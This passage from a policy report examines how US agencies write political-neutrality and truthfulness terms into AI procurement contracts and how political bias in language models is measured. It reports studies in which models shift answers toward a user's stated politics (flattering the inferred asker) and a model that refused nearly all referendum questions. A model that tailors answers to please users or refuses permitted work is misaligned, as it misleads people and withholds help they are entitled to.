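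If the Department of Energy finds repeated inaccuracies or material instances of systematic bias, the contractor must fix them at no extra charge by adjusting the model or its configuration. A developer that sells directly to the department can do this fairly easily, but a reseller can't retrain another company's model. The department tries to solve this by making the clause bind subcontractors at every level, which works only if the developer agrees to sign. A reseller that can't get that agreement will probably either raise its price to cover the risk or not bid.

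The Energy Department has also strengthened the payment terms. Vought advised agencies to label certain disclosure requirements as material, whereas in Energy's clause the parties agree that compliance with the principles themselves is material and a condition of payment. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Escobar*, that wording wouldn't settle a False Claims Act case, but a plaintiff could at least argue that the department had paid for neutrality and not only for documents about it.

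The Department of Energy first gives a contractor in breach written notice and time to correct the problem. If the contractor doesn't correct it, Energy can withhold payment, suspend particular features, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or end the contract. A bad evaluation may be the most serious of these for a company that sells to many agencies, because other contracting officers consult these evaluations when they compare bids.

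### The Interior Department's memo

Interior's instructions were much shorter. In *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a memo signed in January 2026, McInerny and Brandon told contracting officers to include terms ensuring that any LLM complies with the principles in Vought's memo, and to identify which requirements are material. They offered no clause to copy, so two Interior offices could buy the same chatbot under different definitions of neutrality, one copied from Vought's memo and the other written from scratch.

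The neutrality requirement is one of many terms, most of which concern data rights, software code and security. McInerny and Brandon seem at least as interested in speed, since they want Interior to explore rewarding "responsible risk acceptance" with recognition and bonuses. But two of their general instructions could help with neutrality. They tell evaluation teams to test AI products before choosing a winner, to the maximum extent feasible, which could give Interior evidence about a model that doesn't come from its vendor. They also tell Interior to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. An office that included a bias test in those standards could reverse an update that made the model more partisan.

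### GSA's drafts and the first round of comments

The neutrality terms are a small part of GSA's clause 552.239-7001, which deals mainly with protecting government data. They drew attention because of how widely the clause could apply. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected it to apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedules, which are catalogs of pre-negotiated offers that agencies order from. GSA rewrote the terms twice in seven months.

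| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contractor's duty** | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Must "ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
| **Example of a banned ideology** | DEI | None | None |
| **Government's right to suspend use** | Until the vendor solves the problem | Until the vendor solves the problem | At any time |
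| **Vendor's liability for decommissioning** | All reasonable costs | Up to a percentage of contract value | Up to 25% of the affected order |

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It followed the wording of Trump's order closely and restored the reference to DEI that Vought had dropped. Under the draft, the contractor "must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments", but GSA left out the order's two exceptions, for judgments that the user requested and for those the user could readily see.

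A model that writes a partisan speech on request would probably have complied anyway, because the judgment in the speech comes from the user. The loss of the other exception mattered more, because Vought lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle largely through disclosure. Under GSA's March wording, a vendor that had deliberately built in an ideological judgment would have been in breach even if it had disclosed it. The phrase "commercial efforts" softened this somewhat. GSA did not define the phrase, but it presumably meant the steps a company would normally take for its other customers.

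GSA also reserved the right to test the model at any time with its own benchmarks, for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. The contractor had to supply an interface for running the tests automatically, but GSA did not have to reveal the questions or the scoring. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test, a problem Hickok had warned about. But a vendor could have lost its contract over a test it had no chance to examine, and then had to pay for removing the system.

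In the first round of comments, which GSA extended to April 3, companies mostly criticized parts of the draft other than neutrality. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) lists objections to the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components, its unlimited license for the government and GSA's informal way of making the rule. The license covered "any lawful Government purpose", and a related term barred the system from refusing work because of a company's own policies.

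GSA removed both of those terms from the second draft, published on June 17. It also narrowed the clause from all AI to LLMs that process government data and dropped the DEI example. But it tightened the neutrality duty by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance with the principles, without the allowance for commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues call this the only area where the June draft was stricter. They warn that a contractor can no longer excuse a failure by pointing to its supplier's commercial practices, and advise contractors to discuss built-in content moderation and safety guardrails with their suppliers.

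The June draft also listed ways a contractor might introduce a partisan judgment. Venable (2026), another law firm, quotes the list, which includes "training data selection, fine-tuning", system prompts and the reference documents that a model consults before it answers. The list covers most of the ways bias can enter a model, and a vendor couldn't claim that a biased document library was separate from the model. But the ban covered only judgments that the contractor introduced intentionally, so it was narrower than Energy's clause.

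GSA gave vendors much of what they wanted on procedure. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a new requirement that the government give a vendor specific written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the vendor could owe decommissioning costs. The government would also have to disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding against it. Vendors would no longer risk having to give up source code, model weights or trade secrets.

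### What the companies and civil-liberties groups said in the second round

GSA received more than 75 comments by its August deadline. Many concerned the fact that the company signing the contract often has no control over the model. Palantir, which sells a software platform that can run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for how a third party's system behaves (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). It wanted GSA to withdraw the rule completely and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make rules for the whole government.

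Nvidia, the chip company, argued that the June draft would shut open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, out of federal contracts. The developer of such a model may never see government data or even know that a federal contractor is using the model, so it can't accept contract terms. Microsoft also raised concerns about open and third-party models.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a large share of sales through GSA contracts, submitted *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). According to Will, the group wrote that contractors who merely operate or supply somebody else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". That argument is fair for resellers but weaker for developers, who control their models' training, although even they can't guarantee that every political answer will be balanced.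 The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026), a trade association for federal contractors, welcomed the narrower license but wanted a phased start and more workable terms for developers of open-weight models.

The neutrality terms were one of the main concerns in a joint letter from civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). The groups wanted the terms removed because they feared that officials would use them to push a political agenda. Contractors also wanted them removed, but because they feared making a promise they couldn't keep.

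### The final text

At the end of September, GSA released a final text without most of the language critics disliked. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final text drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity." The model must still acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In effect, GSA kept a weaker truth-seeking requirement and dropped neutrality as a separate duty.

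Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded to the removal with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes show how unworkable the requirement is, "both technically and contractually". She also acknowledged that there were limits to what GSA could do while the executive order stands.

Two parts of the old approach remain. First, a contractor must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request. GSA has deleted the list of those principles from the clause, so a vendor would have to look up their meaning in Trump's order or Vought's memo. Second, the government can still test the model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase GSA has not explained. "Unsolicited" suggests that a speech the user requested wouldn't count. "Ideological" could cover anything from an endorsement of a candidate to a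 sentence about systemic racism in an answer about housing.

Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said that testing for bias is hard to criticize in itself, because bias is a significant problem in AI models. But she worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company that produced it. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", but he considers the shorter clause less open to political abuse than the drafts.

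The final text seems to reduce vendors' legal risk more than their commercial risk. Without a neutrality duty in the contract, an agency would struggle to terminate a vendor for cause just because its model failed a test for ideological content. But the government can now suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. A vendor paid by usage would lose revenue as soon as a suspension began, even if it had not broken any term.

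GSA also responded to the complaint about control. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet and oversee subcontractors, and must pass the clause down only to those that do AI work involving government data. This largely follows Nvidia's position that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". However, contractors are excused from passing down the foreign-control rules only for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and data as well as their weights. The exception doesn't cover models with only public weights, which Nvidia had defended.

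GSA widened the clause again in one respect. The June draft exempted LLMs inside common commercial products such as word processors, but the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. An agency that buys an AI writing assistant for its office software will therefore probably need the clause.

Despite GSA's softer wording, Vought's memo still requires other agencies to put both principles into new LLM contracts and orders. An agency that orders a chatbot through GSA may therefore have to add its own neutrality term. If the Energy Department placed such an order, the vendor could have to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy under GSA's terms and also supply a model that favors no viewpoint under Energy's.

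### When a vendor must report weaker guardrails

Both Energy and GSA want to know when a model's safeguards change. GSA's final clause gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes outputs less truthful or the model less capable. In the two drafts, the seven days ran from the day the contractor identified the change. The March draft also listed what the notice should include: the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any new limitations.

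Suppose a developer updates its model on June 1. On June 10, its safety team finds that the new version will write convincing phishing emails, which the old version refused to do. If the developer is also the contractor and the deadline is counted from the discovery, it must tell the government by June 17. By then, federal staff could have been using the new version for 16 days. If a reseller holds the contract and learns of the problem only on June 20, the deadline could slip to June 27. A company that doesn't test its updates may never find the change.

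Under the notice rule, a company may weaken its guardrails but must notify the agency, which can then suspend the model or add its own controls. A developer that makes its model stricter has to report the change only if it makes the model perform worse. GSA lists weaker guardrails alongside greater bias as problems that a buyer should hear about, which is evidence against the idea that its clause treats safety measures as a form of bias.

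The Department of Energy requires contractors to give written notice before making material changes to "safety policies, or content-moderation configurations" that are likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety, whether for better or worse. This gives officials time to object, but it could also delay an urgent repair. If a developer discovers that users can trick its model into giving dangerous instructions, it will want to block the trick that day. Read literally, Energy's clause requires it to send written notice first. According to Pullin and colleagues' summary, GSA's June draft allowed notice "as soon as practicable" when a change was unplanned or resulted from a security emergency. Energy's clause has no such exception, but it also sets no minimum notice period, so an email sent just before the repair might be enough.

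### What the 25% cap means in dollars

GSA's final clause caps a vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected task or delivery order (a single purchase under a larger contract).

If an agency terminates a $400,000 chatbot order for cause, it might spend $60,000 exporting its records, $50,000 removing the chatbot from its website and internal systems, and $40,000 moving staff to a replacement. If all of this counts as decommissioning, the total is $150,000. The vendor's share is capped at 25% of the order, so the vendor pays $100,000 and the agency covers the other $50,000. Under the March draft, the vendor would have owed the full $150,000 if the costs were reasonable. If the total had been only $60,000, the vendor would have paid all of it under either version.

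The June draft also had a cap, but according to the law firm PilieroMazza, the contracting officer would set it as a percentage of the contract's value. If the $400,000 order belonged to a $4 million contract and the officer chose 5%, the cap would have been $200,000, and the vendor would again have owed the full $150,000. The final version is better for vendors because they know the percentage in advance and the cap for one failed order isn't based on the value of the whole contract.

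The cap gives agencies very little protection on heavily discounted products. At xAI's price of 42 cents per agency, the cap of a quarter of the order comes to about ten cents, so the agency would pay almost the entire cost of removing the model. Energy's clause has no provision for decommissioning costs, so its contracting officers would need another contract term to recover them.

### Where the rulemaking stands

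GSA put the clause into effect without completing a formal rulemaking. It used a class deviation, an authorized departure from its acquisition regulation that applies to a whole category of contracts. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the June notice that invited comments, had left open whether the agency would use a deviation, a formal rule or both. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from October 19. They can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled a November 6 update to add the clause to its main Schedule program.

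A formal rulemaking is supposed to follow, with publication in the Federal Register and another round of public comments. GSA had given no dates for this when it issued the deviation. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation.

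## How do defense buyers apply the neutrality requirement?

Trump's order and Vought's memo apply to the military's ordinary purchases but not to national security systems. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added his own standard, "model objectivity", which does not exempt those systems. The Department of Defense has since issued contract templates for Vought's requirements, but it does not appear to have published a test for Hegseth's standard.

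### Which defense purchases Vought's memo covers

The exemption depends on the system a model runs in, so the same model can be subject to the neutrality requirement in one office and exempt in another.

| Purchase | Does Vought's memo apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for drafting emails on an unclassified network | Yes | Routine office work |
| The same chatbot on a classified network | No, but encouraged | The system handles classified information |
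| Assistant that summarizes companies' bids | Usually | Routine business application |
| Chatbot that answers recruits' questions online | Yes | Public service, so buyers may want extra documents |
| Tool that drafts intelligence assessments | No, but encouraged | Intelligence work |
| Tool that proposes targets | No, but encouraged | Military command and weapons |

The classified email chatbot meets the legal definition because a system that always handles classified information qualifies whatever its users do with it. The definition leaves out routine administrative applications, but only among systems that would otherwise qualify as critical to a military or intelligence mission. Hegseth wants GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, to offer commercial models to three million civilian and military staff at every classification level. A sergeant could then ask the same model the same question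 on two networks, and the neutrality rules would cover only one of the answers. The difference may be small in practice, since the developer would probably supply the same model card for both.

*Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a company alleges that the Army used AI inappropriately to make a $450 million award. Partisan slant would hardly matter in a tool that compares bids, but the truth-seeking principle would matter a great deal, because a company could lose the contract if the tool summarized its offer falsely.

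General-purpose LLMs are now used in targeting. Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, and *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the US campaign against Iran. Vought's memo doesn't require any neutrality documents for that use.

The Department of Energy's letter (2026) also binds contracting officers at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so the department has a similar division to manage.

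In a footnote, Vought referred buyers of the exempt systems to existing policies, including the Defense Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI and its directive on autonomous weapons. The 2022 plan implements ethical principles from 2020, one of which calls for deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. So defense buyers already had a rule about bias, though not about ideology. Four weeks after Vought signed his memo, Hegseth ordered his staff to bring all of the department's AI guidance into line with a new strategy.

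### Hegseth's standard of "model objectivity"

Hegseth signed the strategy on January 9, 2026, in the name of the Department of War (2026), as the administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025. Most of its six pages concern speed. He dealt with ideology in a single paragraph near the end, which contains these instructions:

- The department must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with their ability to give "objectively truthful responses".
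- It must use models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
- Within 90 days, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, must establish benchmarks for model objectivity as "a primary procurement criterion".
- Within 180 days, the under secretary for acquisition must put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

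"Any lawful use" terms let the government use a model for every lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's own usage limits. Hegseth put them alongside the ban on ideological tuning, but they address a different problem. Removing a model's usage limits doesn't make it politically balanced, and a balanced model can still come with a contract term that prohibits using it for surveillance. Neither Trump's order nor Vought's memo requires developers to remove their usage limits.

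Hegseth's ban also differs from the neutrality principle in Trump's order because it restricts which models the department may "employ", rather than which models agencies buy. Read literally, "employ" covers models the department already has, models it downloads for free and models on classified networks.

In another respect the ban is narrower than the order's rule, because it covers tuning only when the tuning interferes with truthful answers. Suppose a developer trains a model to describe one party's tax plan warmly and the other's coldly, without getting any fact wrong. The developer has broken the order's rule by intentionally encoding a partisan judgment, but under Hegseth's wording the department could arguably keep using the model.

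Hegseth also left out the order's exceptions for judgments that the user requests or can readily see. This could affect military simulations, one of the strategy's flagship projects. A planner may want a model to play a Chinese officer who reasons from Communist Party doctrine. If the planner sets this up with a prompt, the order allows it, and Hegseth's ban probably doesn't apply because nobody has tuned the model. If the department pays a company to train a model for the role, the tuning is ideological by design, and the model will assert things that its makers know to be false. Nobody is likely to enforce the ban here, but the text contains no exception, so an official would have to rely on common sense.

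Trump's order requires a model to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Hegseth asked for objectively truthful answers and didn't mention uncertainty. This is the most important omission for intelligence work, because most questions that reach an analyst involve incomplete or contradictory information. Mark Dalton, senior policy director for technology and innovation at the R Street Institute, a think tank, asked in the institute's *Tech leader* what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

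Evaluators can partly check a model's judgments about intentions. If an analyst asks whether troops massing on a border will invade this month, nobody can mark the reply true or false that day, but evaluators can collect many such forecasts and check whether events the model rated as 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. They would eventually see if a model consistently overrated the threat from one country.

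Targeting priorities are harder to score, because later events don't show whether they were right. Whether to strike a bridge that both soldiers and refugees use depends on the law and on how much risk to civilians a commander will accept. A developer that trained its model to give civilian deaths more weight would build in a value judgment without making the model less truthful. Dalton thinks Hegseth's requirement "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning". He accepts that military AI needs factually accurate outputs, but his objection is strongest for recommendations like whether to strike the bridge, where accuracy doesn't determine the answer.

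### What happened to "responsible AI"

Hegseth placed all of this under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", followed by the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The term had previously been much broader. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, responsible AI was the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy from design through use. The 2022 plan divided this approach into 64 lines of effort.

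In a speech on January 12, Hegseth defined responsible AI as objectively truthful AI (Inside Government Contracts, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). This definition omits some kinds of problems that the older plan covered. For example, a model can answer every question truthfully and still be easy for an enemy to manipulate, or fail without warning when its network connection drops.

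Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy does not mention ethical use, but that Hegseth did not explicitly rescind the department's long-stated preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. He seems not to have rescinded its responsible AI policies generally, either. GAO still describes the 2022 plan as the source of officials' duties and recommends that the Chief Digital and AI Office address shortages in its responsible AI workforce. Because Hegseth gave "responsible AI" a new meaning without repealing the documents that contain the old one, a program manager can find support for either meaning.

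Hegseth's first choice of model after signing the strategy was a strange fit for it. On the day the department announced the strategy, he said staff would get access to xAI's chatbot Grok on department networks, including classified ones. Defense One describes Grok as "noted for its partisan, even Nazi, slant", and xAI had acknowledged political bias in Grok 4's model card. Grok may have been acceptable under a reasonable test of factual accuracy, but the department had no objectivity test of its own to apply because the benchmarks were not due for another three months.

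### Whether the benchmarks and the contract terms appeared

The benchmarks were due on April 9, 2026, and the standard "any lawful use" language on July 8. The department does not appear to have published either. In February, Inside Government Contracts noted that the "any lawful use" clause was not yet public. The phrase has instead appeared in individual agreements, including one with OpenAI, and was central to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

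The closest public counterpart to the benchmarks is a program called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the solicitation, which the department's Defense Innovation Unit released on March 11 in partnership with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The two offices wanted a set of government benchmarks and a "harness", the software that runs a model through the tests and scores it. The harness would work on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks and apply the same criteria to every vendor's model. Bidders for the benchmark work had to explain how they would make the tests hard to game.

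Companies had until March 24 to respond, 16 days before Hegseth's deadline, so the program was very unlikely to produce finished benchmarks in time. It's also uncertain whether the program will measure objectivity. The features DefenseScoop describes include automated attacks on the model, performance on damaged networks, and comparisons of people working with and without AI, but not political slant. The government could add that later.

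Bidders need to know which criteria decide who wins a contract. The department may also have internal benchmarks that it uses only as private quality checks, and keeping those from developers would make them harder to train for. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. If those models had to pass an objectivity test first, neither the test nor the scores are public.

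### What the June 2026 presidential memorandum added

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a directive on AI in the "national security enterprise", which includes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) extends the neutrality requirement to the systems that Vought had exempted, but only in a single phrase. Under the directive, American AI "shall neither be developed nor used by the national security enterprise" for censorship or unlawful surveillance, or to "embed ideological bias".

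The grammar of the neutrality requirement makes it unclear whom it binds. It could restrict only what the government develops and uses, as the White House described it in the fact sheet, or it could also apply to companies that develop models for the government. Trump defines eleven terms, including reliability, robustness and steerability, but not ideological bias.

Companies can't safely ignore the phrase, however, because they could lose their contracts. The memorandum requires the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to order the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, which include the ban on embedding ideological bias. The rule also covers subcontractors, so supplying a model through an integrator such as Palantir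 would not protect a developer.

This penalty is very different from the one in the 2025 order. NSPM-11 doesn't give companies time to correct the problem or charge them for removing the model, but a company could lose many contracts at once. An agency may terminate them for convenience, without proving a breach. Because NSPM-11 uses the words "repeatedly" and "pattern", one bad answer isn't enough to trigger the penalty, but it doesn't specify how many bad answers make a pattern.

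Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to one year for suppliers they need, and must report each exception to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. The text doesn't specify whether they can renew an exception. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's policies will become contract requirements, which would give vendors more definite terms to comply with.

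The termination rule probably has more to do with developers' usage limits than with political bias. In the memorandum, Trump devotes a detailed sentence to the policy that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, but mentions ideological bias only as an item in a list. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, connects the memorandum to the Anthropic dispute and reads it as an attempt to prevent "corporate overreach". He overstates the rule when he says it requires the termination of any AI program with unauthorized corporate provisions, because Trump's wording concerns a repeated pattern of conduct and not a single contract term. But his account of the motive fits the text better than a crackdown on political slant would.

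The approval requirement could also slow down corrections. Suppose a developer finds that its latest model gives slanted summaries of news about one country's elections, and fixes the problem by retraining it. For a civilian agency under GSA's clause, the developer could install the new version and report the change if it had a material downside. For a system that troops depend on, the developer would need approval first, and users would keep reading slanted summaries until it was granted. The rule is reasonable because an update that fixes one problem can cause another in the middle of an operation.

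NSPM-11 may yet bring defense buyers closer to the civilian rules. In it, Trump ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days and said it should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other systems. He cited Vought's April 2025 memo on using AI as an example, not the one on neutrality. If the policy's drafters also followed the neutrality memo, intelligence buyers would have to request model cards and acceptable use policies, as civilian buyers do. Trump also wanted standard testing methods within 120 days but asked for publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether the methods include tests for bias.

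### The October 2026 templates

On October 20, more than seven months after Vought's deadline for new purchasing policies, John Tenaglia, the Defense Department's principal director for pricing, contracting and acquisition policy, sent the military departments and several commands a memo with three templates, which Harper describes:

1. A memorandum in which the office that needs the product selects the documents it wants from vendors.
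2. Wording for the solicitation that tells bidders what to submit.
3. Contract language for the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes what the company must deliver.

Tenaglia wrote that compliance with Trump's order and Vought's memo is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the templates to the "context and risk level" of each purchase. This approach is looser than the Energy Department's single clause but more helpful than Interior's memo. The Army and the Navy could therefore buy the same chatbot under different neutrality terms.

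Suppose an Air Force base wants a chatbot to help staff write routine correspondence on an unclassified network. The office that will use it fills in the first template and probably asks only for Vought's four basic items, because the risk is low. The contracting officer copies the second template into the solicitation, and bidders attach their documents to their proposals. The third template adds the neutrality terms to the statement of work, so a vendor that ignored them would not be delivering what the Air Force ordered. A recruiting chatbot for a public website would go through the same steps, but the office might also tick the boxes for system prompts and bias tests.

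The department's guidance closely follows Vought's. In Harper's account, the sentence on how much information different sellers can provide is identical to Vought's, except that "contractor" replaces "vendor". The department therefore took on the weaknesses of a system based on documents. But it also adopted the rest of Vought's approach, including its allowance for disclosure, and did not add a political test of its own.

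Harper does not mention Hegseth's objectivity standard when describing the memo, and Tenaglia presented the guidance as support for the order and for Vought's memo. A contracting officer who follows the templates will know which documents to collect but not how to score objectivity, which Hegseth had made a primary criterion nine months earlier.

The templates might also miss some of the department's largest AI deals. Tillipman explains that the department often seems to buy frontier AI through "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible deals that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Chief Digital and AI Office used one for its two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Such a deal includes only the protections the two sides negotiate. Vought's memo applies to any "solicitation or order for procurement of an LLM" and doesn't mention other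 transactions. The department could include neutrality terms in them anyway, and the order's purpose suggests it should, but a company with enough leverage might negotiate those terms away.

### Speed, testing and an undefined criterion

In *Professor* (Kirkland 2026), Tillipman objected that Hegseth had made objectivity a primary buying criterion "without defining it". She predicted that losing bidders would file protests (formal challenges to a contract award).

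A bid protest might start with two companies offering the Army chatbots at similar prices. Officials ask each model 50 questions, decide that one sounds more objective and choose it. The losing company protests that the solicitation never explained how the Army would judge objectivity, and that officials marked its model down for answers that were accurate but unwelcome. Without a published standard, the Army would have trouble showing that it had treated both companies alike. It could avoid the problem by giving objectivity little weight, but then the criterion would be called primary while having little effect on the decision.

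Hegseth also used the phrase "primary procurement criterion" for rapid deployment, telling the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. That deadline is much easier to check than objectivity, which nobody has explained how to check. When the two conflict, officials will probably put the deadline first.

Tillipman's other criticism is about testing. She told Kirkland that 30 days is "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing frameworks, and that the question is "which testing, documentation and certification baselines survive". Hegseth included "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of those policies,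 though it is badly written and could also mean that he wanted to remove obstacles to testing. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

The board's waiver power could extend to the neutrality rules. The board presumably can't waive a presidential order, but the objectivity benchmarks come from Hegseth's own memo and have no basis in statute, so a program could ask the board to waive them to save time. According to Tillipman, the strategy doesn't mention any safeguards to replace those the board waives.

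Dalton also called the 90-day deadline for the benchmarks "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". More than six months after that deadline, the department appears not to have published any. This supports his view, although the department may simply have given the benchmarks a low priority.

Hegseth argues for speed because the US is competing with other militaries. He wrote that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Speed could also improve truthfulness, though he didn't make that argument. Newer models generally make fewer factual errors, so a unit that waits a year for a certified model may get less accurate answers during that year. The department also has more reason than most agencies to care about hidden tuning. If a model quietly adjusts its output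 to avoid offence, as Gemini's image tool did, the result is embarrassing in a consumer app, but in an intelligence summary it could hide a fact that someone's life depends on.

But that is also a reason to test, because a developer's next version can lean differently from the last one without anyone intending it, and under the 30-day rule the department would constantly install new versions. In June, Trump moved partway towards the critics' position by requiring "rigorous" testing and evaluation in NSPM-11. Klare sees this as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance.

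Testing for political slant need not slow buyers down much. Once a set of questions and a scoring method exist, software can run a new model through thousands of prompts in hours, well within 30 days. Writing the questions and agreeing on what counts as a good answer take far longer, and Hegseth gave his staff three months to do both.

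## Can a model's political neutrality be measured?

Researchers can measure several kinds of political slant in a model's answers, but they have not agreed on what neutrality means, so a model can do well on one test and badly on another. Four kinds of test are common.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | Asks the model to agree or disagree with political statements | A score near the middle, or equally close to both parties' voters |
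| Paired prompts | Gives the model the same task from two opposed sides | Equally good help for both sides |
| Ratings of slant | Shows the model's answers to people of both parties | Neither party's supporters see a lean |
| Factual consistency | Asks for facts on behalf of many different users | The same facts for everyone |

Vought's memo and the Energy Department's clause both mention paired prompts, but neither sets a passing score. The Department of Defense does not appear to have published its objectivity benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from academics and the developers themselves.

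### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. A popular one is the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that scores people from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social questions. Models usually score on the left.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the Political Compass and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. When the prompt didn't indicate who was asking, all six leaned left on all three tests. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of items. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user identified as a conservative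 Republican, that figure fell to 14–43%. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models infer who is asking and partly give the answer that person wants. When asked to describe the likely user behind an unmarked question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. They also predicted that this user would want the Democratic answer 75% of the time. A model's description of its own inferences is weak evidence of why it gave an answer, and a model that starts at 77% has little room to move further left. But the swing to the right is too large to fit a fixed ideology. A questionnaire score from an anonymous prompt is therefore a poor guide to the answers a federal employee who has mentioned their politics will get.

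The format of the test also affects a model's score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes 300 versions of the Political Compass test, which varied the language, the instructions, the order of the options and other details. Most of the eight open models in the study leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores depended heavily on the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format. A tester who wanted a particular result could probably find a version that produced it.

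A questionnaire may also fail to predict how a model handles a concrete decision. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to a 75-question Swiss survey with those of 184 members of parliament. The models' answers placed them left of the parliament's center. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. In these votes, five of the eight models analyzed agreed most with a centrist party, and a model's survey position did not predict how it voted.

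The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so some models' training data may have included the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time, which suggests it was recalling results more than judging the proposals. Models that recalled the results would tend to agree with whichever parties are usually on the winning side.

Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, at about the same rate for progressive and conservative ones. That result is balanced on a left-right scale, but an official who asked Grok to assess a new policy would be consulting a model that opposes almost any change. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in the main version of the test, so Barmettler left it out of the analysis.

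### Paired prompts and the developers' own tests

Paired prompts are closer to office work because the model has to write or analyze something. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. One prompt might ask for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an argument for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main measure, even-handedness, was whether the tested model helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Two other measures were whether its answers acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused.

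| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
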